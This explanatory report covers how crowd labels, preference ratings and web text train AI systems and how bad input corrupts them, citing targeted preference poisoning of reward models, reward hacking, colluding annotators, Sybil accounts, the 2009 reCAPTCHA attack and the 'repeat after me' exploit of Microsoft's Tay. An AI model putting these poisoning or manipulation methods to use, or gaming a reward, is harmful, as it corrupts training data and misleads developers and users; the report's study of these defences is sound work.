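# Training AI with labels and feedback from internet users, and how bad or hostile input corrupts it

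## How internet users teach AI systems, and how their input goes wrong

AI systems learn from data, and people on the internet supply a great deal of it. Some are paid to name what is in a picture or pick the better of two answers. Others contribute without thinking about AI, by pressing a thumbs-up button in a chat app or correcting a date on Wikipedia. Engineers use the term *human in the loop* when people's judgments regularly go into training or correcting a system. These judgments let developers teach things that nobody knows how to write down as rules, such as what makes an answer helpful. But developers don't know most of the contributors, and a model can learn from their mistakes and hostile input as well as their knowledge.

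### Four routes into a model

The simplest way for internet users to teach an AI system is to label data. A *label* is an answer that a person, called an *annotator*, attaches to a piece of data, such as "cat" for a picture or "unsafe" for a message. A program trained on enough labelled examples can then label new ones, though how well depends on the annotators. In *Get Another Label?*, Sheng, Provost and Ipeirotis (2008) flipped a set share of the labels in a standard dataset about mushrooms and trained a program on the result. The program eventually classified new examples perfectly when every label was right, but extra data didn't help when only half were right, because labels for a yes-or-no question are then no better than coin flips.

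A second way people teach AI systems is by judging what a model produces. An annotator or user may rate a single answer or compare two. Two answers to the same prompt, with a record of which one a person preferred, make a *preference pair*. Developers like comparisons because people find it much easier to tell a good answer from a bad one than to write a good one (Lambert, 2025, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*). The preferred answer may still be wrong, because the person only chose the better of the two.

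The third route is users' behaviour in a product. A thumbs-up is *explicit feedback*, a deliberate rating. *Implicit feedback* is whatever a company infers from what users do. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues at Meta (2025) mention several possible signals: whether someone continues the conversation, the tone of their next message, and whether they come back the next day. These signals appeal to the researchers because they come from the people who use the product, whereas paid annotators follow researchers' guidelines and may want quite different things. Han and colleagues also call user feedback sparse and "occasionally adversarial".

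The last route is public text. Before any rating or labelling, the developer of a language model trains it to predict the next word in an enormous body of text, most of it from the web. In an example from Lambert, a large model from Meta at this stage was given the words "The president of the united states in 2006 was". It named George W. Bush, then continued with executive orders, a treaty on plant varieties and facts about the calendar, much as a scraped web page might. People wrote the web pages in the training text for human readers. Nobody screened these writers as annotators, and anyone who can publish a page can in principle join them.

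### From ratings to a changed model

A rating does nothing by itself. OpenAI's InstructGPT, a 2022 model whose training recipe Lambert treats as the canonical one, shows how ratings change a model's behaviour. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, describe three steps:

1. About 40 contractors, whom OpenAI chose with a screening test, wrote examples of good answers. OpenAI trained its existing model GPT-3 to imitate them, using about 13,000 prompts.
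2. The contractors ranked batches of four to nine answers to the same prompt. A ranking of four answers yields six preference pairs, a ranking of nine yields 36. From these pairs OpenAI trained a *reward model*, a second model that reads a prompt and an answer and outputs one number, its prediction of how people would rate that answer.
3. The language model wrote answers to fresh prompts, the reward model scored them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusted the language model so that high-scoring kinds of answer became more likely.

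The score used in the third step only approximates what people want. Training too hard to raise it produces answers that score well without being any better, a failure known as *reward hacking*. OpenAI therefore added a penalty for differing too much from the model of step one.

The contractors preferred the answers of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) to those of the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion. Only 40 people had this much influence on the model, and they would have had just as much if their intentions had been bad.

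A false rating changes a reward model most when it contradicts a confident prediction. If answer A has the score a and answer B the score b, the predicted chance that a person prefers A is 1 / (1 + e^(b − a)). Equal scores give 50%, a lead of one point gives about 73%, and a lead of two points gives about 88%. Training adjusts the scores to fit the recorded choices as well as possible, and it adjusts them most where the prediction was most wrong. If A is already two points ahead, another vote for A changes little because the prediction already fits. A vote for B, honest or not, has about seven times as much effect on the gap, in the opposite direction.

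Honest votes also conflict. Ouyang and colleagues screened and coached their annotators, who still agreed with each other 72.6% of the time, a rate the researchers consider high for such a task. They also note that the procedure fits the model to the preferences of a specific group, mostly their annotators and researchers, rather than to broader "human values".

Some newer methods skip the reward model. Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains the language model directly on preference pairs, raising the likelihood of the preferred answer relative to the rejected one. Kahneman-Tversky optimization (KTO) uses thumbs-up or thumbs-down ratings of individual answers. Both methods still rely on the same human judgments, including the bad ones.

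### Who gives bad input, and why

Most bad input is probably careless rather than hostile. Sheng and colleagues attribute noisy labels to a lack of expertise, dedication or interest.

Conscientious contributors can still be biased. Lambert lists several biases found in preference data, including a preference for longer answers and for answers that flatter the user or agree with the user's beliefs. No single vote of this kind looks like an error, and the reward model learns the bias as part of what people want.

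Other contributors have something to gain. A paid annotator may click at random to finish sooner. *Preference Poisoning Attacks on Reward Model Learning* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a firm that wants a recommendation system to rank its competitor's product lower. Malicious contributors want the system itself to misbehave. A *troll* gives abusive input or false feedback on purpose. *Poisoning* is more calculated, and means adding or altering training data or feedback so that the trained model behaves as the attacker wants. Wu and colleagues describe several ways to do this, including creating fake accounts, taking annotation jobs, bribing existing annotators, and using malware to submit answers from other people's devices.

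The pattern of errors often matters more to the developer than the motive behind them. Random errors by different people tend to cancel out, but errors in the same direction add up. *Mitigating Observation Biases in Crowdsourced Label Aggregation* (2023) tests both patterns by adding two kinds of simulated worker to real labelling data: "spam workers", who pick labels at random, and "colluding workers", who all give the same label to steer the majority. Errors can also add up without collusion, as when many annotators independently prefer the longer answer.

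Preferences are especially hard to check. For factual labels, a developer can mix in *control questions*, whose answers it already knows, and drop the people who fail them. Which of two poems is better has no known answer, so, as Wu and colleagues argue, even a manual check cannot reliably separate a planted preference from an unusual one. In their most extreme experiment, on a safety dataset, flipping 0.3% of the comparisons made the attack succeed nearly every time. The attacker chose which comparisons to flip, which is much more effective than flipping them at random.

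### What a majority vote can fix

The usual remedy for unreliable annotators is to ask several of them the same question and combine their answers into one result. This is called *aggregation*, and the most familiar method is majority vote. If three annotators each answer a yes-or-no question correctly 80% of the time, independently of one another, their majority vote is correct about 90% of the time.

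If three annotators are each right 80% of the time, their majority is right 89.6% of the time. The probability that all three are right is 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.512. Exactly two can be right in three ways, each with a probability of 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.128, which adds 0.384. With five such annotators, at least three must be right. The probabilities of five, four and three correct answers are 0.3277, 0.4096 and 0.2048, which add up to 94.2%.

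If two of the five annotators agree to vote for the wrong answer every time, the majority is right only when all three honest annotators are. The panel's accuracy then falls from 94.2% to 51.2%, barely better than a coin flip and far worse than that of any one honest annotator. If the same two people had guessed at random instead, the panel would still have been right 82.4% of the time.

Adding people does not help if the colluders keep their share. If colluders make up 40% of a large crowd and the other 60% are right 80% of the time, the expected vote for the correct answer is only 48%, and a larger crowd makes the wrong result more certain. With annotators this accurate, the wrong answer is expected to win once colluders exceed 37.5% of the crowd.

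The first assumption behind all this is that annotators do better than chance. Sheng and colleagues show that when they do worse, adding more people makes the majority answer less accurate. If each annotator is right 40% of the time, a majority of three is right 35.2% of the time and a majority of five is right 31.7% of the time. An annotator who is good on average can still be right less than half the time on a particular kind of question, such as a picture that fools nearly everybody.

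Of the assumptions behind majority voting, independence is the one whose failure is hardest to notice. Secret voting does not guarantee it, because people who never communicate still share evidence, concepts and circumstances, and whatever misleads one of them is likely to mislead others, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) explains. Badly worded instructions, for example, would mislead a whole workforce at once. Voting works well in practice when errors are independent. In *Social Turing Tests* (2012), crowds of online workers judged whether social-network profiles were fake, and the majority made far fewer errors than individual workers did, though it still fell short of experts. The paper describes the method as very accurate "as long as errors by turkers are uncorrelated". Turkers are workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks.

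A plain majority also gives every vote equal weight, so less reliable annotators can outvote a better one. If three people are right 65%, 80% and 95% of the time, their majority is right about 91% of the time, so the developer would do better to use only the best annotator's labels. One solution is to estimate each annotator's reliability and weight the votes accordingly. But this, like a plain majority, relies on each account belonging to a different person.

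### One person, many accounts

The two colluders in the panel of five could be one person with two accounts. Computer scientists call this a Sybil attack, after Douceur's *The Sybil Attack*, which studied it in networks of computers that rely on one another without a central authority. Such networks guard against faulty members by giving the same job to several of them, the same logic as a majority vote. One party posing as several members defeats this safeguard.

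Douceur examined the obvious defences. A network can make every newcomer prove that it has its own resources, for instance by solving a computational puzzle, but then a party with ten times the resources of the weakest honest member can pass as ten members. If the tests are not simultaneous, an attacker can use one machine to pass any number of them in turn. Letting established members vouch for new ones fails once enough of the established members are fake. He concluded that without a trusted authority to certify identities, the attack is always possible under realistic conditions.

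Many internet platforms have no such authority and instead text a code to a phone number before opening an account. University of Cambridge's *Price of a bot army revealed across hundreds of online platforms*, published in December 2025, reports that the average price of one fake verification over a year was 26 cents in the United States, 10 cents in the United Kingdom and $4.93 in Japan, where SIM cards cost more and buyers face photo ID rules. A thousand verifications at the British price would cost about $100, though not all of them would work. When the researchers tried to verify fake American Facebook accounts, one large vendor's numbers worked 21% of the time and another's over 90%. A phone check therefore raises the price of a vote by an amount that might matter to someone doing it for fun, but not to a company or a government.

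Platforms can also look for fake accounts after they join. The survey *Towards AI-Empowered Crowdsourcing* (2022) describes a system that groups workers who behave alike and then uses control questions to expose the fake groups. This depends on the fake accounts resembling one another, and language models make it easy to give each account its own behavior. In *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy* (2025), Schroeder, Cha and colleagues warn that teams of AI agents could infiltrate communities and fabricate a consensus. As of October 2026, this was still mostly a forecast. In *Automated Disinformation and Malicious AI Swarms* (2026), Schroeder and Badji found no clear evidence of fully autonomous swarms running influence operations at scale, although the components are improving quickly and becoming easier to get.

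### Questions to ask of any such system

The ratings used to train InstructGPT came from about 40 screened people, but most of the prompts came from customers trying out OpenAI's models online. OpenAI used at most 200 prompts per user ID. This limits how much one person can contribute only to the extent that getting a second ID is hard.

The developer might combine the input by counting votes, fitting a single reward model to everyone's choices, or scoring users rather than single messages, and each method gives an attacker a different target.

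Paid staff with an answer key can catch a mislabelled picture of a cat. They have much less to check against when a user lies about a preference, and nobody can read the whole web to check it for bad input.

Damage from bad feedback is hard to find and undo after training because a model contains no record of which rating changed which parameter. On a wiki, by contrast, an editor can *revert* a bad change in seconds, restoring the earlier version of the page. A developer who discovers a poisoned batch of feedback will usually have to return to a copy of the model from before that batch or train again without it. Either option requires having kept the old copies and a record of who contributed what.

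## Image and word labelling: Mechanical Turk and reCAPTCHA

Two systems from the 2000s collected millions of labels from strangers on the internet. On Mechanical Turk, which Amazon launched in 2005, people did small tasks for a few cents each. reCAPTCHA had unpaid users type two distorted words to get into certain websites, which helped transcribe old books and newspapers. The people running these systems mostly didn't know who was answering, so they relied on repeated labelling and control questions to check the answers.

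### How ImageNet got its labels

ImageNet, a collection of several million photographs sorted into categories, was probably the most influential dataset built using Mechanical Turk. A subset of more than a million pictures in 1,000 categories was for years the standard test of image recognition.

*ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (2014) describes how the researchers collected candidate pictures for a category, such as Burmese cats, and asked Mechanical Turk workers whether each picture contained one. This meant the workers didn't have to choose among 1,000 category names.

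The number of workers per picture depended on how hard the category was to recognise. The researchers found that they might need five people for a good consensus on Burmese cats but many fewer for cats in general. For each category, they first collected many votes on a sample of pictures and used them to estimate how likely a picture was to belong to the category, given each combination of yes and no votes. For the remaining pictures, they kept buying votes until that probability passed a preset threshold. This method spends more on pictures that workers disagree about, but it gives less protection when workers agree on a wrong label, because the probabilities also come from workers' votes.

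Some wrong labels got through. *Automated Cleanup of the ImageNet Dataset* (2021) shows a mouse labelled "polecat". Mice weren't among the 1,000 categories, so no label would have been right (the closest was "hamster"). In other cases people didn't recognise what they saw, or the picture contained several things and the dataset allowed only one label.

In *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets* (2021), Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller measured how common labelling errors are. They used software to flag suspicious labels and then asked crowd workers to check them. They estimated that at least 6% of the labels were wrong in ImageNet's validation set, the 50,000 pictures that researchers use to test their programs. A program that recognised every picture correctly would therefore have scored no more than about 94%. Across ten standard datasets, the estimated error rate averaged at least 3.3%.

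*Are we done with ImageNet?* (2020) describes an attempt to relabel ImageNet's whole validation set. Image-recognition models proposed labels for each picture, and the researchers kept the original label without human review if every model agreed with it. Five people reviewed each of the remaining 24,889 pictures, judging up to eight possible labels at a time. They answered yes or no only if they were 95% sure, and "maybe" otherwise. Allowing several labels per picture fixes a problem that extra votes could not, because a photo of a laptop on a desk has more than one right label. Skipping pictures the models agreed on saved about half the work, but models trained on ImageNet may have learned some of its mistakes and so agreed with wrong labels.

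### Testing the workers

Testing workers also became standard. A requester (Mechanical Turk's word for a customer) could require newcomers to pass a qualification test, then keep checking them with control questions during the job.

In *Crowdsourcing scoring of immunohistochemistry images* (2016), members of the public estimated what share of the cancer cell nuclei in microscope images of tumours had a brown stain. They chose one of four grades, from A for under 1% to D for over 50%. Pathologists had already graded 250 images, which the researchers used in an entry quiz and mixed in with the other images during the work.

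Even a short quiz keeps out most people who click at random. If a quiz has five questions with four options each and requires four correct answers, a random clicker passes 1.6% of the time, while someone who is right 90% of the time passes 92% of the time. Continuing the test during the job catches people who try only in the quiz.

All this depends on workers not knowing which questions are the tests. A pool of 250 test questions is hard to memorise, but regular workers can soon learn a pool of only a few, or share the answers. The choice of test questions also affects what they measure. For *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (2025), researchers recruited workers on Prolific, a rival of Mechanical Turk, and took four test questions from examples on which earlier annotators had agreed very strongly. Such easy questions catch people who aren't reading, but they don't show how well someone will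 do on hard cases. The researchers also admitted only workers with approval ratings of 95% or more. An approval rating records how often earlier customers accepted a person's work, including any bad answers they didn't notice.

Weak screening of crowdworkers is expensive. *Who is the Pronoun Pro?* (2026), a study of whether "they" in a sentence means one person or several, discarded the work of 23 of its 41 crowdworkers but still had to pay all 41, which raised the cost of 100 usable examples from $40.98 to $93.33. Local students cost $68.75 per 100 examples. They were also more accurate, at 80.8% against 68.5% for crowdworkers who called themselves experts in English, but there were too few students for the difference to be statistically significant.

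### Estimating reliability without an answer key

Throwing people out also wastes information, because a bad worker's mistakes often follow a pattern. Someone who calls every small furry animal a cat is still worth listening to when they say that a picture does *not* show one. In 1979 the statisticians Philip Dawid and Allan Skene published a way to find such patterns without knowing any of the right answers. They were thinking of doctors who disagree about patients, but the method suits crowd work well, and researchers have used it widely as an alternative to majority voting. It goes like this:

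1. Guess the true label of every item, usually by majority vote.
2. Treat the guesses as true and draw up a table of error rates for each worker. For each true label, it gives the share of the time that the worker chose each possible answer. Count how common each label is as well.
3. Use the tables to calculate, for every item, how probable each label is given the answers it received.
4. Go back to step 2 with these probabilities in place of the guesses, so that a picture with a 70% chance of being a cat counts as 0.7 of a cat. Repeat until the numbers stop changing.

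Suppose Ann, Ben and Cal look at 40 pictures and say whether each shows a cat. The majority says "cat" for 20 pictures and "no cat" for the other 20. The last column of this table gives the result of the first round.

| Ann | Ben | Cal | Number of pictures | Majority vote | Probability of a cat after one round |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| cat | cat | cat | 14 | cat | 99% |
| cat | no cat | cat | 4 | cat | 91% |
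| cat | cat | no cat | 1 | cat | 87% |
| no cat | cat | cat | 1 | cat | 31% |
| cat | no cat | no cat | 1 | no cat | 30% |
| no cat | cat | no cat | 4 | no cat | 2% |
| no cat | no cat | cat | 9 | no cat | 3% |
| no cat | no cat | no cat | 6 | no cat | 0.1% |

Ann agreed with the majority on 95% of the cat pictures and 95% of the others. Ben agreed on 80% of each. Cal said "cat" for 95% of the cat pictures, but also for 45% of the others.

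For just one picture, Ann said "no cat" and the other two said "cat". If the picture shows a cat, the chance of getting these three answers is 0.05 × 0.80 × 0.95 = 0.038. If it doesn't, the chance is 0.95 × 0.20 × 0.45 = 0.0855. The two labels were equally common to begin with, so the probability of a cat is 0.038 / (0.038 + 0.0855), or 31%, and Ann's answer is more likely to be right than the majority's.

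The majority label stands for the picture where Ann alone said "cat". The chance of getting these three answers is 0.95 × 0.20 × 0.05 = 0.0095 if the picture shows a cat and 0.05 × 0.80 × 0.55 = 0.022 if it doesn't, so the probability of a cat is 30%. Cal rarely says "no cat" when the picture shows a cat, so his "no cat" is strong evidence, but his "cat" is weak evidence. A single reliability score per worker would hide this difference. Cal would score 75% overall, and Ann's answer would then be chosen for both pictures. Further rounds change the percentages in the table but don't change any more labels.

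### When the unreliable workers agree

The Dawid–Skene method assumes that workers make their mistakes independently, and it needs a starting guess that is mostly right. Workers who collude can violate that assumption and make the starting guess too inaccurate.

If three of five workers agree to give the wrong answer to every question, the majority vote in step 1 is always wrong. Measured against that vote, the three colluders appear to be always right, and two honest workers who are really right 80% of the time appear to be right only 20% of the time. The calculation then treats an honest worker's "cat" as evidence that there is no cat. More rounds can't correct this, because the colluders' apparently perfect records outweigh everything else. Nobody can tell from the answers alone whether three workers were perfect and two were usually wrong, or three lied and two were usually right.

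Colluders can sometimes get a false label accepted without a majority. Suppose two of the five answer honestly except on a few pictures that they want to mislabel, so their error tables show them to be 98% accurate. The other three are right 80% of the time. Even if all three give the correct answer on one of the chosen pictures, the method puts the probability of the false answer at about 97%, whereas a plain majority vote would have chosen the correct one.

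Control questions help because their correct labels are known in advance, so the error tables depend partly on the truth. They expose people who lie all the time, but are much less effective against people who lie on only a few pictures, since those pictures are unlikely to include a control question.

### reCAPTCHA's two words

reCAPTCHA attached a control question to every single answer. A CAPTCHA is a test that websites use to keep out automated programs, traditionally by showing distorted text that people can read and software can't. People were solving more than 100 million of them a day, by the estimate of von Ahn, Maurer and colleagues (2008), in *reCAPTCHA*, and spending a few seconds on each. The researchers wanted to put that time to use. Text-recognition software failed on about 20% of the words in older books with faded ink, and professional transcribers were too expensive for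 most documents.

Two text-recognition programs read each scanned page. If they disagreed about a word, or it wasn't in the dictionary, reCAPTCHA showed it to website visitors next to a control word with a known spelling. Visitors had to type both words, which appeared in random order. If a visitor typed the control word correctly, reCAPTCHA counted their answer for the unknown word as a vote.

reCAPTCHA accepted a spelling once it had 2.5 votes. Each person's answer counted as one vote and each program's guess as half a vote, so two people who agreed with one of the programs were enough. About 68% of words needed only two people. A spelling that neither program had guessed needed three. If the first three people agreed with each other but with neither program, the word also became a control word for later visitors. If six visitors asked for a different pair before any spelling had been accepted,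 reCAPTCHA dropped the word as unreadable.

Von Ahn and colleagues tested reCAPTCHA on 50 *New York Times* articles from 1860 to 1970, which contained 24,080 words. It got 99.1% of the words right, with 216 errors, while one of the programs on its own got 83.5% right. The professional transcripts used as the answer key had contained 189 errors before the researchers corrected them, so unpaid visitors who each saw a word or two out of context did almost as well as professionals.

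The researchers had also considered a poisoning attack. Visitors' answers could turn an unknown word into a control word, so an attacker might teach reCAPTCHA a false spelling and later use it to pass the test. The researchers called this infeasible because three visitors would first have to get three different control words right, and a program guessing at random would manage that once in 10^15 attempts. But the calculation applies only to software that can't read the control words, which a human attacker can do easily.

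### The attack of 2009

Human attackers appeared in April 2009, as Music Machinery's *moot wins, Time Inc. loses* (2009) describes in detail. Users of the message board 4chan, calling themselves Anonymous, were rigging *Time* magazine's online poll on the world's most influential people. They wanted 4chan's founder, known as moot, to come first, and the first letters of the top 21 names to spell "marblecake, also the game". Their programs cast thousands of votes a minute until *Time* added reCAPTCHA to the poll, which immediately blocked them.

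The group tried to write software that could read the words, and failed. Then they noticed that a person could often tell which of the two words was the control. They planned to type that one correctly and answer "penis" for the other, thousands of times. Once reCAPTCHA had accepted this as the spelling of enough unknown words, their programs could get back in by typing it every time. They also enjoyed the idea that the word would end up scattered through digital books as a side effect.

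The attack had little effect because the attackers were a tiny share of the people answering and could not choose which words they saw. Von Ahn told Music Machinery that reCAPTCHA served more than 400 million tests a week and sent each word to several random users, while the group submitted about 200,000 answers in all. If all 200,000 had come in one week and contained the planted word, they would have made up 0.05% of that week's answers, and the chance that the first three people to see a given word were all attackers would have been one in 8 billion. Among 100 million words, there would have been about a 1% chance of at least one false spelling.

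Von Ahn thought that the attackers would have needed at least 100 times as many answers to have any effect. At that scale they would have supplied 5% of the answers and cast the first three votes on one word in 8,000, making them a million times as likely to corrupt a given word. The agreement rule protected reCAPTCHA against a small group, but a large enough group could have overcome it. Maurer, the service's chief engineer, said that it also had filters for people who always typed offensive answers. A commenter pointed out that the attackers could have typed an inoffensive word such as "cabbage" instead.

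Anonymous did win the poll. A core of about a dozen people typed the words by hand, some for more than 40 hours, and restored the message with roughly the same 200,000 answers that had barely affected reCAPTCHA. *Time*'s site let one person vote up to 30 times a minute, and the group could aim each vote at any candidate who was out of place. Most of moot's votes came before reCAPTCHA was added. According to The Next Web's *Time Magazine names 4chan founder as the most influential person* (2009), he finished with nearly 16.8 million votes, which is consistent with the tens of millions that programs had cast before then.

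The reCAPTCHA team, replying to a question from Scott C (2009) in *Time.com Hack of reCAPTCHA*, advised sites to record details such as IP addresses and timing, and to delay removing suspicious votes. Cheats who see a vote rejected immediately learn what gave them away.

Google bought reCAPTCHA that September and moved it away from transcribing text in 2014. By 2023 OpenAI's GPT-4 could solve CAPTCHAs, so a correctly typed word no longer showed that a person had typed it. By then, a correct label from a paid annotator no longer showed that a person had done the work either.

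### Workers who answer with chatbots

A control question can't distinguish a careful worker from one who pastes the question into a chatbot, because the chatbot usually gets it right too. In 2023, Veselovsky and colleagues gave Mechanical Turk workers a text to summarise, and estimated from their keystrokes and writing that between 33% and 46% had used a language model.

Later studies suggest that this also happens on other platforms. *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?* (Velutharambath, Falk and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2025 finding by Zhang and colleagues that 34% of participants on Prolific admitted to using language models for open-ended questions. It also reports a survey of 100 researchers who had collected written answers from crowdworkers, 44 of whom had noticed answers that seemed to come from a language model. Among those with more than five years' experience, 60% had. The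 true figure is hard to estimate because researchers who worry about the problem were more likely to take part, but many others may have missed it in their own data.

Precautions don't reliably keep out machine-written answers. Of the 44 researchers who noticed such answers, 41 had expected them and 31 had taken measures, mostly warnings and attention checks. About a third of those 31 had disabled copying and pasting, which slows cheating but doesn't prevent it. Researchers mostly have to guess from writing style and suspiciously fast work, and software detectors are unreliable. Nine of the 155 respondents to this survey said they had used AI to fill in parts of it.

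Machine-written answers also undermine aggregation. If several workers consult the same model, they tend to make the same mistakes. Of the 44 researchers, 14 had noticed that answers from different workers were strikingly similar. The Dawid–Skene method estimates workers' reliability from how well their answers agree, so it would give these workers more weight than people who did the task themselves.

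Some of the people who train the leading chatbots also use AI to do the work. *People Training OpenAI's AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI* (Cox, September 2026) reports that several contractors lost their jobs for this. *OpenAI Contractors Fired for Using AI on ChatGPT Training Work*, a summary of Cox's report in International Business Times, adds that some of the projects involve more than 10,000 contractors. The guidelines forbid reviewers to use AI detectors, which they describe as unreliable, and tell them to judge the overall pattern of a person's work instead. Reviewers are also forbidden to tell anyone why they are under suspicion, for much the same reason that the reCAPTCHA team recommended deleting votes with a delay. Mercor, which supplied some of the contractors, said that its contracts prohibit the use of language models and that it removes anyone it catches using them.

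Many workers who use chatbots for these tasks are probably never caught. HuffPost Greece's *«Αιμομιξία» στην Τεχνητή Νοημοσύνη* reports on *New Scientist*'s interviews with paid AI trainers. One said that only the most careless are caught, since anyone can tell a chatbot to avoid its usual style. Another had broken the rules himself before he was promoted to a job catching others who did. It is uncertain how much this harms the models. Mark Lee of the University of Birmingham told the magazine that training only on machine-written text makes models much worse, but that even 10% of human data may be enough to prevent this.

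One contractor who had worked for several firms told 404 Media, Cox's outlet, about a different habit: choosing answers at random, or picking the worst one on purpose. The contractor doubted it made much difference. That is probably true for one person among thousands, but the effect would add up if many bored annotators deliberately picked the worst answer.

### Spam at Scale AI

Some annotators don't try to give a plausible answer. Landymore's *The AI Company Zuckerberg Just Poured $14 Billion Into* summarises a 2025 *Inc.* magazine report on internal documents from Scale AI, one of the largest annotation companies. The documents are about a programme that was supposed to provide experts to train Google's models. Between March 2023 and April 2024, contributors flooded the programme with "spam", the documents' term for gibberish, false information and text from ChatGPT. Many got paid for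 it.

Former contractors said that basic checks were missing. The work often required advanced degrees, but a former manager said that nobody verified them and that there were too few reviewers to track down spammers. The manager said the company once assigned 800 spammers to a single team. Some spammers who were caught came back by using a VPN, which hides a computer's location. In memos and guidelines, Scale also called for excluding contributors from whole countries, including Egypt, Kenya, Pakistan and Venezuela. This penalises honest workers there, and spammers can get round it just as easily with a VPN.

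Scale AI said that the story contained many inaccuracies, and that the documents showed it had "clear safeguards in place to detect and remove spam" before anything reached customers. The two accounts are partly compatible, because a company can receive a great deal of spam and still remove most of it. It is unclear how much spam ended up in the data that trained Google's models. Scale's filtering seems to have made mistakes in both directions. *Scale AI Leaks Meta, Google, xAI Confidential Files* (Ticong, 2025) describes files that marked some workers as cheats and others as "mistakenly banned".

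Google and OpenAI both moved their work away from Scale in mid-2025, but this is weak evidence about Scale's quality. OpenAI's decision became public days after Meta, a direct competitor, had invested billions in Scale and hired its founder (Metz, 2025, *OpenAI is phasing out Scale AI work following startup’s Meta deal*).

### From cheap clicks to expert hours

Amazon stopped accepting new Mechanical Turk customers on 30 July 2026 and closed the service on 30 September. It gave no specific reason, according to TechRepublic's *Amazon Mechanical Turk to Shut Down Sept. 30 After 21 Years* (2026), although AI can now do some of the simple tasks that the service used to sell. The marketplace once had more than 500,000 workers. Krista Pawloski, a worker and organiser who had used it since 2008, says in Mint's *Amazon shuts down Mechanical Turk* that it had been declining for years as workers moved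 to newer competitors.

Spending has shifted to companies that hire professionals. Mercor alone had annualized revenue of $2 billion by June 2026, according to Dagens PS's *Så mycket tjänar läkare och jurister på att träna AI*. Mercor says it pays its experts an average of $111 an hour, while the average AI trainer in the industry earns $31. Doctors, lawyers and engineers write problems that are too hard for current models, then correct the models' answers.

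*他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* (2026), from the Chinese news site ifeng (凤凰网), describes one of these workers, Katya, a writer who had lost her work to ChatGPT. To join Mercor, she did an interview with an AI, passed a background check and signed a contract that required monitoring software on her computer. On her first project, several hundred people made up questions that a chatbot user might ask, wrote an ideal answer to each, and listed in detail what made it ideal. Developers want such lists so that they can score matters of judgment, such as whether an advertisement is any good. Two days after Katya started, the project stopped without warning.

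Insecure work like this gives people reasons to cut corners. Bianet's *Humans in the machine* describes a communications expert whose client sharply reduced the time allowed for each task, refused to pay for tasks that ran over, and tripled the number of people competing for them. A worker who can't finish in time may well use a chatbot.

Having several people do the same task, the usual defence against bad answers, is also much more expensive here. Each of Katya's tasks took several hours. At Mercor's average rate, a three-hour task costs $333, so having five people do it independently would cost $1,665, whereas five votes on a picture of a cat used to cost less than a dollar. On Katya's project, another worker reviewed each answer instead.

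## Microsoft's Tay: a chatbot that learned from public conversation

Seven years after 4chan users spelled out a message in *Time*'s online poll, users of the same message board attacked Microsoft's chatbot Tay. Microsoft put Tay on Twitter on 23 March 2016 and took it down about 16 hours later, after it had called feminism a cancer and posted that Hitler would have done a better job than the American president. There is little evidence for the common claim that internet users taught Tay to be hateful in less than a day. Many of the worst posts repeated text that users had dictated, and Microsoft never published what Tay learned from its users, if it learned anything.

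### What Microsoft built

Tay imitated the slang of Americans aged 18 to 24. Anyone could talk to it on Twitter or on the messaging apps Kik and GroupMe, or send it a photo to caption. Kati London, the Microsoft researcher who led the project, told BuzzFeed News that Tay was "really designed to be entertainment". Microsoft also hoped to use what it learned in other products.

Microsoft disclosed little about how Tay worked. It had built the bot from anonymized public data and from material by a staff that included improvisational comedians. Vanian (2016) reported in *Microsoft Unveils Sarcastic Millennial Chat Bot Powered By Artificial Intelligence* that Tay would also record its conversations to tailor its replies to each person. Microsoft advertised that Tay would get smarter the more people talked to it. When BuzzFeed News asked how, London called that "part of the special sauce".

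Microsoft clearly described only one way that Tay learned from users, which was to remember things about each person it talked to. With that kind of memory alone, a troll would mostly spoil their own conversation. A troll could affect what strangers heard if Microsoft also retrained Tay's model on new conversations, or if Tay stored users' sentences and reused them with other people.

Two days after the launch, Peter Lee, Microsoft's head of research, described the preparations in *Learning from Tay's introduction* (2016). He wrote that the team had added "a lot of filtering", run studies with diverse groups of users and stress-tested Tay under various conditions. The filtering made Tay give a canned reply about Gamergate, an online harassment campaign against women in the video game industry, but it didn't cover Hitler. Before the launch, BuzzFeed's reporter asked Tay whether it would kill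 Hitler as a baby, and it answered "Of course".

### Sixteen hours on Twitter

Russell Thomas, then a doctoral student in computational social science, reconstructed a timeline from 4chan's /pol/ board for his blog, Exploring Possibility Space (2016). The first thread about Tay appeared at 11:00 on launch day. For nearly six hours, people on the board provoked Tay more or less at random, with no sign that they knew how it worked. At about 16:50, a Twitter user discovered a command by accident. If someone wrote "repeat after me", Tay replied that it would try, then posted that person's next message as its own. Five minutes later, somebody posted instructions for using the command on /pol/.

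Trolls then shared screenshots of only the last step, so Tay seemed to have come up with the words itself. The Verge's *Twitter taught Microsoft’s AI chatbot to be a racist asshole* (2016) reports that Tay had posted more than 96,000 tweets by the time it signed off shortly after midnight. That is an average of about 100 a minute.

Microsoft's explanation changed over the next two days. The company first described Tay as a machine learning project and said that some of its responses were inappropriate "as it learns". It then blamed a "coordinated effort by some users to abuse Tay's commenting skills". Finally, Lee wrote that "a coordinated attack by a subset of people exploited a vulnerability in Tay", and that Microsoft had prepared for many kinds of abuse but had made "a critical oversight for this specific attack".

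Lee didn't name the vulnerability. "Repeat after me" is the obvious candidate, because it was a specific flaw that a tester could have missed and an attacker could explain to others in one sentence. Lee also apologised for images, so the photo captions may have been part of the problem.

The word "coordinated" may suggest more planning than there was. *Microsoft Says It's Deeply Sorry For Its Offensive Chat Bot* (Vanian, 2016) traced many of the pranksters to 4chan and a similar board, 8chan. On 4chan, which anyone can use without an account, Thomas found strangers sharing a trick. Nobody has published a count of the attackers, and the trick didn't need many. A single person could make Tay say chosen words, whereas reCAPTCHA accepted a new spelling only after several people had typed it independently.

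### Dictated or learned?

A bot that repeats a sentence on command has not learned anything from it. It is uncertain how many of Tay's offensive posts were produced this way. The Verge searched Tay's tweets and attributed many of the nastiest to copying. *Repeat After Me* (2016), a post on the security blog flyingpenguin, examines tens of thousands of tweets and concludes that users dictated the offensive ones in almost every case, but it includes only a small, non-random sample.

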